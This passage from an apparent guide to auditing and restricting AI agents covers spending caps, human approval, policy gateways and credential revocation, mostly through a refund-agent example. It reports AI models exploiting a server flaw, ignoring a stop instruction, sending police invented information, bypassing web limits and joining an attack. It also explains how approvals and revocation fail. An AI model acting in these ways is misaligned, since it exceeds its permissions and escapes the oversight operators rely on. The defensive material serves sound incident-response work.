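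Even the full review didn't find everything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for a closer look, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to outside systems. Few companies have the means or the need to search on this scale. The refund agent's month of work is about 28,000 cases, and software could screen all of them before people read the suspicious ones.

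Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and it restarted the cyber evaluations once it had added new safeguards.

### Anthropic's internet suspension of October 2026

By October the review had expanded beyond cybersecurity. Anthropic published the results on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* summarises the cases. When a university's online analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in one of its scripts and used it to run commands on the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite an instruction to stop before submitting. In one run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, which the recipients' system marked as spam. In other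 runs, models used access tokens to get public information that normally costs a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, even though it considered the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Such a broad restriction makes sense because different models, on unrelated tasks, had worked around an obstacle or ignored an instruction, so blocking the particular websites would not have solved the problem. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude had also done this in internal use, which restricting evaluations does not address.

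Like any cut in authority during an audit, the suspension makes the behavior being audited harder to observe. Claude can't submit a real form without the live web, so internal evaluations can no longer show directly whether it would still do so if it had access. Much of the evidence will have to come from the transcripts of evaluations, internal use and training that Anthropic is continuing to review.

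Anthropic says it will keep the limits until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. This condition for ending the suspension is vague because it doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate for the safeguards. Anthropic tested its new blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools stopped every one. The people who built the tools presumably knew those cases, so a test on workarounds they had never seen would be more convincing. Anthropic is also still repairing training environments that reward models for getting round restrictions, six months after the April freeze.

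### What outside auditors can see and publish

Until then, Anthropic had been examining itself. Much of the evidence about a model is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, so the public can't check such an audit directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun giving this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

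CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and access much like an employee's. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

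On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The table gives the terms of four arrangements for which the companies or auditors have published details.

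| Auditor | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them, but no customer data or legally privileged material, and model architecture only case by case | Findings on risks, incidents and company practices; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Reports that Anthropic has approved |
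| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, with six people on site for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, and information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Findings about released models only; OpenAI may ask for redactions |

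In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", which critics say the company has not provided. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

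An auditor limited to selected records and approved staff could easily miss a gap between two teams, like the one that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Auditors also need enough time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, two at first and four on later visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

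Redactions are harder to judge, because a company may have good reasons to remove a passage that is also important evidence. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. A useful safeguard is the right to say publicly that a redaction mattered, which METR has at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will list what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

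An audited company may also ask the auditor to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A delay is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could use, but the contract should set a date after which the auditor may publish even if the repair is unfinished.

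### Opening and closing an audit

Before the audit begins, the company should:

- Write down the question, and list the agents, outside partners and dates that the audit covers. Ask someone outside the team what the list has left out.
- Choose one of the designs. If it involves a cut in authority, record which behaviour the auditors will no longer be able to observe and where else they can get evidence about it.
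- Copy the agent's settings, instructions, memory and logs to a place that neither the agent nor its team can edit, including records from before anyone announced the audit.
- Name the person who may approve an urgent change during a freeze, and log the time of each one.
- Decide which findings will turn the audit into an incident, and make sure someone is on duty to stop the agent.
- Agree in writing what outside auditors may see, whom they may speak to, what the company may redact and when they may publish.
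- Set an end date, and decide who can extend it.

Before closing the audit, it should:

- Have the auditors state what they read, how they chose it and what they asked for but did not get.
- Resolve every warning, with a written reason and a second reviewer's agreement for each one it dismisses.
- Test each repair before the repaired part goes back into use.
- Lift any precautionary cut that the findings don't support. If a cut stays, give it an owner, a review date and return criteria.
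- Release the changes that piled up during a freeze a few at a time. If they all go in on the first morning, the agent that the auditors studied no longer exists.
- Withdraw the auditors' temporary credentials.

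## Choosing how far to reduce autonomy

A company that reduces an agent's autonomy has to choose how strict the limits should be and how widely to apply them. It can make these choices separately. For example, the retailer could put a mild spending cap on every agent it runs, or completely cut off a single faulty tool.

### From closer logging to suspension

The table lists the main options for the refund agent, from mildest to strictest.

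| Option | What changes for the refund agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More logging | The system also records everything the agent read before it paid | Every wrong payment still goes out |
| Lower spending or rate limits | Payments stop once the agent has refunded $2,000 in an hour | Wrong payments below the cap |
| Shorter sessions | The agent restarts with an empty working memory every 20 cases | Faults in the instructions or the model |
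| Approval for selected actions | A worker approves refunds above $100 | Faults that produce small refunds |
| Approval for every action | A worker approves every refund and email | Whatever the worker misses |
| Read-only access | The agent looks up orders and prepares cases but can't pay | Bad recommendations, and leaks if it can still send messages |
| Advice only | The agent loses its database login and answers questions from what a worker pastes in | Bad advice that the worker follows |
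| Suspension | The agent receives no cases | Delays for customers |

A spending cap of $2,000 an hour would give the support team an hour, instead of 15 minutes, to respond to a worst-case fault before losses reach the $2,000 the team can tolerate. Customers would rarely notice the cap, because the agent normally refunds a little under $1,000 an hour.

Shorter sessions help when an agent goes wrong gradually, for instance because a misleading email stays in its working memory and affects later cases. They don't help with a bad instruction that the agent loads again at every restart. If the agent keeps long-term notes, the team can also freeze a suspect note or stop the agent from retrieving it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists both measures. Anything the agent wrote while relying on the note may still contain the error.

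Read-only access can be riskier than its place in the table suggests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends it as the default but advises companies to restrict reading separately from writing, because some data are sensitive. If the refund agent could still read the order database and send email, it could email a customer's address to a stranger. The retailer should withdraw the email account along with the payment credential.

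Some procedures base the reduction in autonomy on the incident's severity. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* prescribes a kill switch for critical incidents, and for high-severity ones it prescribes disabling the affected tool and switching the agent to read-only mode if possible. But its summary diagram calls for the kill switch at both levels, so responders to a high-severity incident could find conflicting instructions. A company should check its own procedure for such contradictions before an incident.

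### What each option costs the retailer

Suppose the agent grants 400 refunds a day on its own. Of these, 340 are for $100 or less and average $40, and the other 60 average $150. If each review takes two minutes, checking all 400 takes 13.3 staff hours, or $400 a day at $30 an hour. Checking only the 60 refunds above $100 takes two hours and costs $60. These figures include only the time spent reviewing, but emergency cover also requires paying people to stand by. If the retailer suspends the agent, workers have to handle all 1,000 daily cases. At six minutes each, that costs $3,000 a day.

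Reviewing one refund costs $1. It is worthwhile when

*e* × *c* × *L* > $1,

where *e* is the share of refunds that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong refunds that reviewers catch, and *L* is the average loss from a wrong refund. Suppose that reviewers catch 75%, that large and small refunds are equally likely to be wrong, and that workers make no mistakes when they handle cases themselves. The next table adds the staff costs to the losses from wrong refunds that still go out.

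| Option | Daily cost if 0.5% of refunds are wrong | 2% wrong | 10% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | **$113** | $452 | $2,260 | $13,560 |
| Approval above $100 | $139 | **$377** | $1,645 | $9,570 |
| Approval for every refund | $428 | $513 | **$965** | $3,790 |
| Suspension | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | **$3,000** |

Reviewing the larger refunds becomes worthwhile when about 0.9% of refunds are wrong, and reviewing every refund becomes worthwhile at about 3.3%. Suspension is cheapest only when nearly half are wrong. The team can use the same thresholds when it is unsure whether there is a fault at all. For example, a 1 in 20 chance that every refund is wrong gives an expected error rate of 5%, which justifies reviewing them all.

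A fraudster who learns about the $100 threshold can claim $99, so the retailer should also check a random 5% of the smaller refunds. That is 17 refunds a day and costs $17. If 5% of refunds were wrong, these checks would have about an 86% chance of exposing at least one within three days.

### Human approval for every action

The value of requiring a person to approve everything after an incident depends on how many bad requests that person catches, which may be far fewer than 75%. This response is popular because it seems to put people back in control with a single setting.

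Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently can be critical.

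To test people's attention more directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one routine request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for that reviewer, and the testers had less reason to be careful than a company's own staff because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap is very large even with those caveats.

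If the retailer's staff caught only 13.6% of wrong refunds, having them approve every refund would never be the cheapest option. Reviewing refunds above $100 would be worthwhile once 4.9% were wrong, and suspension would become the cheapest option at about 13.8%. A worker who spends two minutes on each refund finishes the fiftieth after an hour and forty minutes.

People did better in two other studies, but they still approved many actions they should have rejected. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who reviewed actions one at a time approved about 40% of the seven. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026), people who saw an ordinary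 approval prompt accepted 55% of the unsafe requests.

One likely reason for the difference is how often something was wrong. Half the requests in the Hossain study were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. A worker checking refunds, 2% of which are wrong, is closer to the testers' position, although checking refunds is the worker's job rather than an interruption to it.

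Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Other users turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. A retailer that requires approval for everything should make sure staff can't turn the requirement off when the queue gets long.

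### What makes approval effective

Reviewers need to see what an action will do. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the filename looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests like this, with 20 people using each of four screens.

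| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

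Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The statement of consequences may have helped further, but the sample was too small to be sure. People also refused more of the safe requests. If the retailer's staff refused good refunds at the rate in the last row, they would turn away about 57 customers a day. The real number would probably be lower, because staff would not expect half the requests to be unsafe. Even so, someone should recheck each refusal.

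For a refund, the screen should show the customer's claim, the delivery record, the policy rule that applies and any other refunds sent to the same bank account that month. These facts should come directly from the retailer's records, since a faulty agent may also summarize them incorrectly.

People pay more attention to approval requests when they receive fewer of them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. It first blocks dangerous actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. The refund agent might be barred from changing bank details, allowed to send delivery dates without approval, and required to get approval for payments above $100. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends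 that the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval.

Rules that limit an agent's autonomy have to settle cases in advance. Yan had one group of participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they let through about 60% of the agent's overreach. The group that had to approve each action individually let through less.

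Asking for approval at a better moment can also help. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at chosen intermediate points, rather than only at the end, cut completion time by 13.5%. If a lorry fire destroys 60 parcels, a worker can check the agent's list of affected customers once, before it pays anyone. The worker is likely to give that one list more attention than 60 separate requests.

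An automated reviewer can screen requests before people see them. The one in Claude Code did much better than the testers, but an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the retailer suspects the agent's model is at fault, it should use a different model as the reviewer, because the same model could repeat the mistake.

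The retailer can measure how often staff catch wrong refunds by adding deliberately wrong ones to the queue and cancelling any that staff approve. After 100 of these, it would know the rate to within about nine percentage points. It should also have reviewers handle some cases from scratch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight needs. That would matter in a reduction lasting months.

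### Matching the scope to the cause

A reduction should cover everything that shares the suspected cause and, as far as possible, nothing else. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) similarly advises responders to focus containment on the specific attack route and consider the effect on the business.

| Suspected cause | What the reduction should cover |
|---|---|
| The agent miscalculates refunds on split orders | Refunds on split orders |
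| One customer is making false claims | That customer's cases, and other claims with the same wording |
| The payment tool sends refunds twice | The payment tool, for every agent that uses it |
| One agent's memory contains a false note | That agent, and any agent that has used its output |
| Somebody edited the refund instructions | Every agent that loads those instructions |
| The vendor updated the model | Every agent on that version, starting with those that can move money |

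The same action can have different causes, which call for different responses. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons for dangerous behaviour. An agent may be overeager, make an honest mistake, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, or pursue a goal of its own. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer from the wrong account. If it mistook a live account for a test account, the retailer can block that account for every agent. If a customer's email contained hidden instructions, the retailer needs to protect every agent that reads customer email. If the model tends to use any account it can find, every agent on that model is suspect, even those that have done nothing wrong so far.

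Stopping the agent that made the mistake is often not enough when other agents have already used its output. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a smart-home system. A planning agent gave a faulty schedule to an assistant that answered users and controlled a lamp. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, blocking the planner's output prevented none of the 13 wrong lamp commands that followed. Blocking all device commands prevented all 13 but also stopped the automation agent's ten correct commands. Tracing which agents had read the schedule and halting only the affected work prevented the 13 wrong commands and let the ten correct ones through. Such tracing requires a complete record of what each agent read, which many companies won't have.

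### When the cause is unknown

If the team doesn't know the cause, it should apply a fairly mild limit to many agents. It can list what the affected cases have in common, such as the model, instructions and payment tool, and require approval for payments by every agent that shares any of them. The agents can still look up orders and prepare cases. Suspending only the agent that was caught would be stricter for that agent but leave the others free to repeat its mistake.

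The team can then narrow the restrictions as evidence comes in. Suppose the retailer runs forty copies of the refund agent, assigns cases to them at random, and finds three wrong refunds. If all forty copies had the fault, the chance that all three refunds came from the same copy would be only 1 in 1,600. Three errors from one copy would therefore suggest a problem with that copy, perhaps in its memory, and the team could release the others after checking their settings. Errors from three different copies would suggest a cause that the copies share, or one involving the customers. The team should release agents because it has ruled out a cause for them, not just because a day has passed without new errors.

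OpenAI's response to the server failure in early July shows how a reduction in autonomy can be too narrow. According to Zhan and colleagues, the company halted the experiments and wiped the software repository that held the agents' message board. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had stopped the agents running at the time, but new ones could still communicate in the same way.

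### How US banks limited their own agents

After the Hugging Face break-in, several large and mid-sized US banks tightened the limits on their own agents in late 2026 as a precaution. No bank had been affected by such an incident. Hindustan Times reported the changes from unnamed banking and industry sources, and some details came from only one of them.

The banks are limiting how long agents can keep working and how much work they can do. They are also restricting the agents' credentials, separating the agents from critical systems, and blocking their access to passwords and activity records. Limits on time and volume need no reviewer and rarely interfere with normal work if a bank sets them sensibly, so they are a reasonable choice when nothing has gone wrong. The sources gave no figures for the limits. They also gave no conditions for lifting them, so the limits are closer to permanent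 restrictions than to temporary reductions.

The banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it started. They are also testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, which could be disrupted if an agent is stopped. Readiness seems to have been uneven earlier in the year. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes a survey of 230 US banking professionals in the first half of 2026. Asked where their bank was least prepared for AI risks, 34% chose kill switches. The headline's 72% combines them with the 38% who chose reporting AI failures to regulators, but a bank may still have some measures in place in its weakest area.

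Banks restrict outside agents separately, and some don't ban them completely. Citi doesn't let these agents log into customers' accounts or make transactions, but it allows limited read-only access through certain approved providers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. An agent with that access can still help a customer plan a budget.

### A full stop or a narrow cut

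A team can stop an agent completely without first diagnosing the problem, and a full stop is easier to check than a set of partial limits. Removing only some permissions works only if the team knows every other way the agent could cause the same harm. Agents are good at finding these other ways because developers design them to try another route when one is blocked. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the automated reviewer stopped it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses an incident in which deleting a company's backup took no more access than deleting its live database, so blocking only the database deletion would have left the backup exposed.

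A narrow reduction in autonomy keeps the service running, and a company can justify it on weaker evidence because it costs less. Requiring approval for every refund costs the retailer $400 a day, while suspending the agent costs $3,000. Even if reviewers miss a quarter of the wrong refunds, the suspicion needed to justify approval is less than a fifth as strong as that needed to justify suspension. A bank that suspends its fraud-detection agent may let through more fraud than the agent's fault would have caused. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance recommends designing agents so that they can keep some functions when others fail. AI laboratories have paused some of their work while continuing the rest.

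The choice should depend mainly on whether the remaining controls will work. If the agent has evaded a restriction, disabled a monitor or lied about what it did, the company should stop it completely, because a partial restriction relies on the kind of control that has just failed. It should also stop the agent if nobody can list the agent's credentials. If the fault is in an instruction or a tool and the logs are intact, a partial restriction is usually better. A company that is unsure can stop the agent briefly while it sets up the partial restriction. For the retailer, a 20-minute stop to withdraw the payment credential would cost about $42 in staff time, and the agent could then go back to preparing cases.

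## Making the reduction take effect

Once the retailer decides that its refund agent may no longer make payments, someone has to make sure that no more go out. Adding "do not issue refunds" to the agent's instructions is quick, but it works only if the agent complies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored such an instruction in Anthropic's evaluations. The instruction also doesn't stop a payment the agent has already scheduled or a helper agent it has already started.

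The stop button in the agent's own software can fail too. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six widely used frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. All six let some actions take effect after the user had cancelled the run. Five can hold an action for approval, but in all five a second action from the same step could go ahead during the wait. For example, the agent could email a customer that a refund is on its way while a worker is still deciding whether to approve it. The tests were small and scripted, and in more ordinary retail tasks the models tended to take such actions one at a time, so the fault may rarely show up in daily work, but a company shouldn't count on that during an incident.

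Khan's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate works only if the agent can't edit or bypass it. If the refund agent holds the payment key, it can contact the payment system directly. The retailer should instead keep the key in the gate, which makes permitted payments for the agent.

### Policy engines

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a design in which an agent's requests to use tools go through a gateway that runs outside the agent. There, software called a policy engine checks each request against written rules. It allows an action only if at least one "permit" rule covers it and no "forbid" rule does, so a single forbid overrides any number of permits.

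While an agent is on probation, a forbid rule blocks every action that writes, executes or deletes. The company removes this rule when it promotes the agent and reapplies it when it demotes the agent. The results for the refund agent would be as follows.

| Action | Is there a permit? | Normal operation | Probation | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
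| Refund $50 | Yes | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Change a customer's bank details | No | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The emergency stop is a single rule that denies everything. AWS says the rule typically takes effect within seconds and doesn't require reinstalling the agent, but AWS gives no measurements.

This design suits a temporary reduction because a responder can add one forbid rule without first finding every permission the agent has collected. The old permits stay in place, so restoring access is equally easy. But removing the forbid rule also activates any permits added during the investigation, so the retailer should first compare the current permits with a saved copy.

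The rule also depends on tools being labeled correctly. If a developer registered the email tool as read-only because it changes no records, the agent can still email customers while on probation. The retailer can find such mistakes by applying the rule in a test system and trying every tool once.

Microsoft (2026) offers similar controls in its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. Its policy engine also checks each action before it runs, and accepts rules in Cedar, the language AWS uses, and in two other formats. Microsoft reports that the engine adds less than 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. The toolkit includes a kill switch and a set of privilege levels. According to the guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, if one step of a task fails or the engine refuses it, the software reverses the steps before it. A newer module lets a company describe in one file where, when and how its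 rules apply. Microsoft designed that file to work with different agent frameworks and policy engines.

AWS's published design puts enforcement in a gateway outside the agent. Microsoft supplies packages that a company installs itself, so the company should check where the enforcement engine runs. If it runs in the same process as an agent that can edit its own code, the agent may be able to switch it off. Microsoft's toolkit is better when a reduction interrupts a task, because AWS's design records the state before each action but leaves recovery to people.

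### The order of revocation

A block at the gateway can stop most of the harm within seconds, but the agent's logins, helpers and scheduled jobs still exist. The retailer can deal with them in this order.

| Step | What the retailer does | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve logs and state | Stops automatic log deletion and copies the agent's instructions, settings, memory and open cases | The shutdown erases the evidence |
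| 2. Block new actions | Applies the emergency rule and sends the agent no more cases | The agent keeps paying while staff work through the other steps |
| 3. Revoke credentials | Cancels the agent's keys and any keys made from them | Someone, or another program, uses a key outside the gateway |
| 4. End sessions | Logs the agent out of every service | A service that checked the key only at login lets the agent continue |
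| 5. Stop agents it started | Traces the work it delegated and stops it | A helper sends the remaining payments |
| 6. Cancel scheduled work | Clears queues, timers and automatic retries | Tonight's batch of refunds goes out |
| 7. Quarantine stored memory | Moves notes, summaries and saved plans out of reach | Another agent reads a false note and repeats the error |
| 8. Confirm from outside | Checks the bank's, database's and servers' own records | The team assumes that a silent agent has stopped |

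Preserving the evidence should take only seconds if the logs already go to separate storage. For its most serious incidents, Microsoft puts the kill switch first, network isolation second and log preservation third. Acting before saving anything is right when money is leaving the company, but a block at the gateway can stop the loss without wiping the program's working memory. Investigators will also need the record of which rules allowed each action and who approved it.

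Steps 3 to 6 are separate because success in one is little evidence of success in the others. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown in which the controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the program exit. But a queue at another company has already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker program there completes the action. Zhu and Wang reproduced the problem in scripted tests with no outside providers. Two runs that only cancelled the task, and one that only withdrew the authority at its source, still accepted an action the agent had scheduled earlier. Two runs that also put a barrier at the point where the action takes effect rejected it.

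One way to build this barrier is to number each version of the agent's authority. In Shajari's trading example, an order joins the queue authorised under version 41. The agent's trading limit then falls, and the version number becomes 42. The last program to handle the order compares the two numbers and rejects the order. In the refund case, the comparison has to happen just before the money moves, since a check at the gateway ten minutes earlier would have passed.

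Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, identifies a case in which the order has to change. Some programs start a task when they stop receiving a regular signal from the agent. If the retailer has a backup job that resends all pending refunds whenever the refund agent's signal is lost, stopping the agent would trigger that job, so the team has to disable it first.

Memory needs careful handling because its contents get copied elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends quarantining a suspect memory and recording what came from it before anyone deletes it. The search for affected material should cover summaries, search indexes, learned skills and saved plans as well as the original note. For example, if a false note says that a certain courier loses half its parcels, deleting the note may leave the same claim in a weekly summary that other agents read.

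During a temporary reduction, the company can keep the agent's identity registered because the agent may return. However, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that if a company only revokes an identity's access, the identity may keep its registration and its trusted connections to other systems, which makes it a dormant threat. The company should therefore set an alert for any attempt to use the identity.

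### Agents started by other agents

An agent can delegate work and some of its authority to other agents. Suppose the refund agent starts one helper that reads courier records and another that prepares payments. AWS's design limits a delegated action to the lowest autonomy level of any agent in the chain, so demoting the refund agent automatically restricts what both helpers can do on its behalf. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and proposes a legal architecture that would invalidate every credential derived from the revoked one, including the helpers' credentials, without needing any of the agents to cooperate.

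Cancelling everything below the suspended agent can stop work that should continue. If the retailer's separate returns agent also uses the courier-records helper, shutting that helper down would interrupt returns. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking the individual act of delegation, so that a helper keeps working only if another valid chain of authority supports it. Zhu and Wang add that the helper must explicitly switch to its other source of authority. Otherwise it could finish the refund agent's work under the returns agent's permission.

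All of these methods depend on records of who delegated what. Tracing is especially hard when a helper belongs to another company, which may keep its own logs and have no duty to share them. Lu notes that when records are incomplete, a shutdown may also have to interrupt unrelated tasks. If the retailer can't tell whose work the payment helper is doing, it should stop that helper. It can leave the courier-records helper running because that helper only reads records.

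### How long a revoked credential keeps working

Many services admit software that presents a token, a temporary pass from a login server. A service can often check the token without contacting the login server, which is fast, but it may then accept a token that somebody has cancelled. API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces, gives the example of a user who is fired 40 minutes after receiving a one-hour token. The two standard login protocols, OAuth and OpenID Connect, have no built-in way to notify the service, so the token may work for another 20 minutes.

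An agent that takes one action a second could take 1,200 more actions in those 20 minutes. If the company disables the agent's owner just after the agent receives the token, it could take 3,600. In general, an agent that takes *a* actions a second with a token that lasts *T* seconds can take up to *aT* actions after revocation, and half that on average if the revocation comes at a random moment.

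The retailer has 15 minutes to detect a worst-case fault in the refund agent and stop the payments. A one-hour token could remain valid for four times that long. A five-minute token would leave ten minutes for people to notice the fault and act.

Short-lived tokens have drawbacks. Forty copies of the agent, each renewing its token every five minutes, would make 11,520 renewals a day, and a login server outage longer than five minutes would stop every copy. Responders also have to block renewals, because otherwise the agent collects a new token. Even then, expiry doesn't end everything the token made possible, because, as Zhu and Wang point out, the agent may already have used it to create another token or to start a job that never checks the original token again.

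The other approach is to notify the services. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard messages that a login server can send to cooperating services so that they can reduce access for "human or robotic users". A message that a session has been revoked would let the payment system log the refund agent out immediately, without waiting for its token to expire.

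These notices reach only the services that have agreed to exchange them. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for products that use the standard. Its use cases include messages for revoked sessions and changed credentials, but a product need not support all of them. The retailer should ask its payment provider which messages it acts on.

A service can also receive a notice and fail to act on it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set up eight gateways that controlled access to files and a database. Two servers received revocation notices, and each passed them to four of the gateways. The researchers then cut the link between one server and its gateways. Both servers acknowledged and stored the notice, so the revocation looked complete to the sender, but 112 of the next 225 actions still took effect. That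 share reflects how the experiment divided the actions between the servers, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice. In another test, with a live agent that chose its own actions, 145 changes went through after the revocation. When delivery worked normally, the gateways refused every action after the revocation.

The sender receives the same acknowledgement in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from the gateways. The retailer would do best to use both methods, because notices can end access in seconds when they work, and a five-minute token limits the damage when a notice is lost.

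### Half-finished work

Killing an agent can corrupt the state of systems that depend on it. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) warns that containment can then cause more damage than the attacker did. Saul draws on the experience of the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents. Because customers often improvise, Saul recommends deciding beforehand how much harm each option would do to the business and who may accept that harm.

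For a refund, the right response depends on how far the agent got.

| When the agent stopped | What to do |
|---|---|
| It had read the complaint but decided nothing | Hand the case to a worker, without the agent's draft if the model is suspect |
| It had prepared a payment but not sent it | Cancel the payment and have a worker decide the case |
| It had sent a correct payment but not the email | Complete the task by having a worker send the email |
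| It had sent a payment and the bank had not replied | Ask the bank what happened before trying again |
| It had sent a wrong payment | Ask the bank to reverse it, and tell the customer |

A worker should complete a task when the consequential part is already done and correct, and when leaving it unfinished would cause harm. Reversing the task is better when the action was wrong and can be undone cleanly. A person should decide anything uncertain. If a customer database is half moved, for example, someone has to find out which copy is current before completing or undoing the move.

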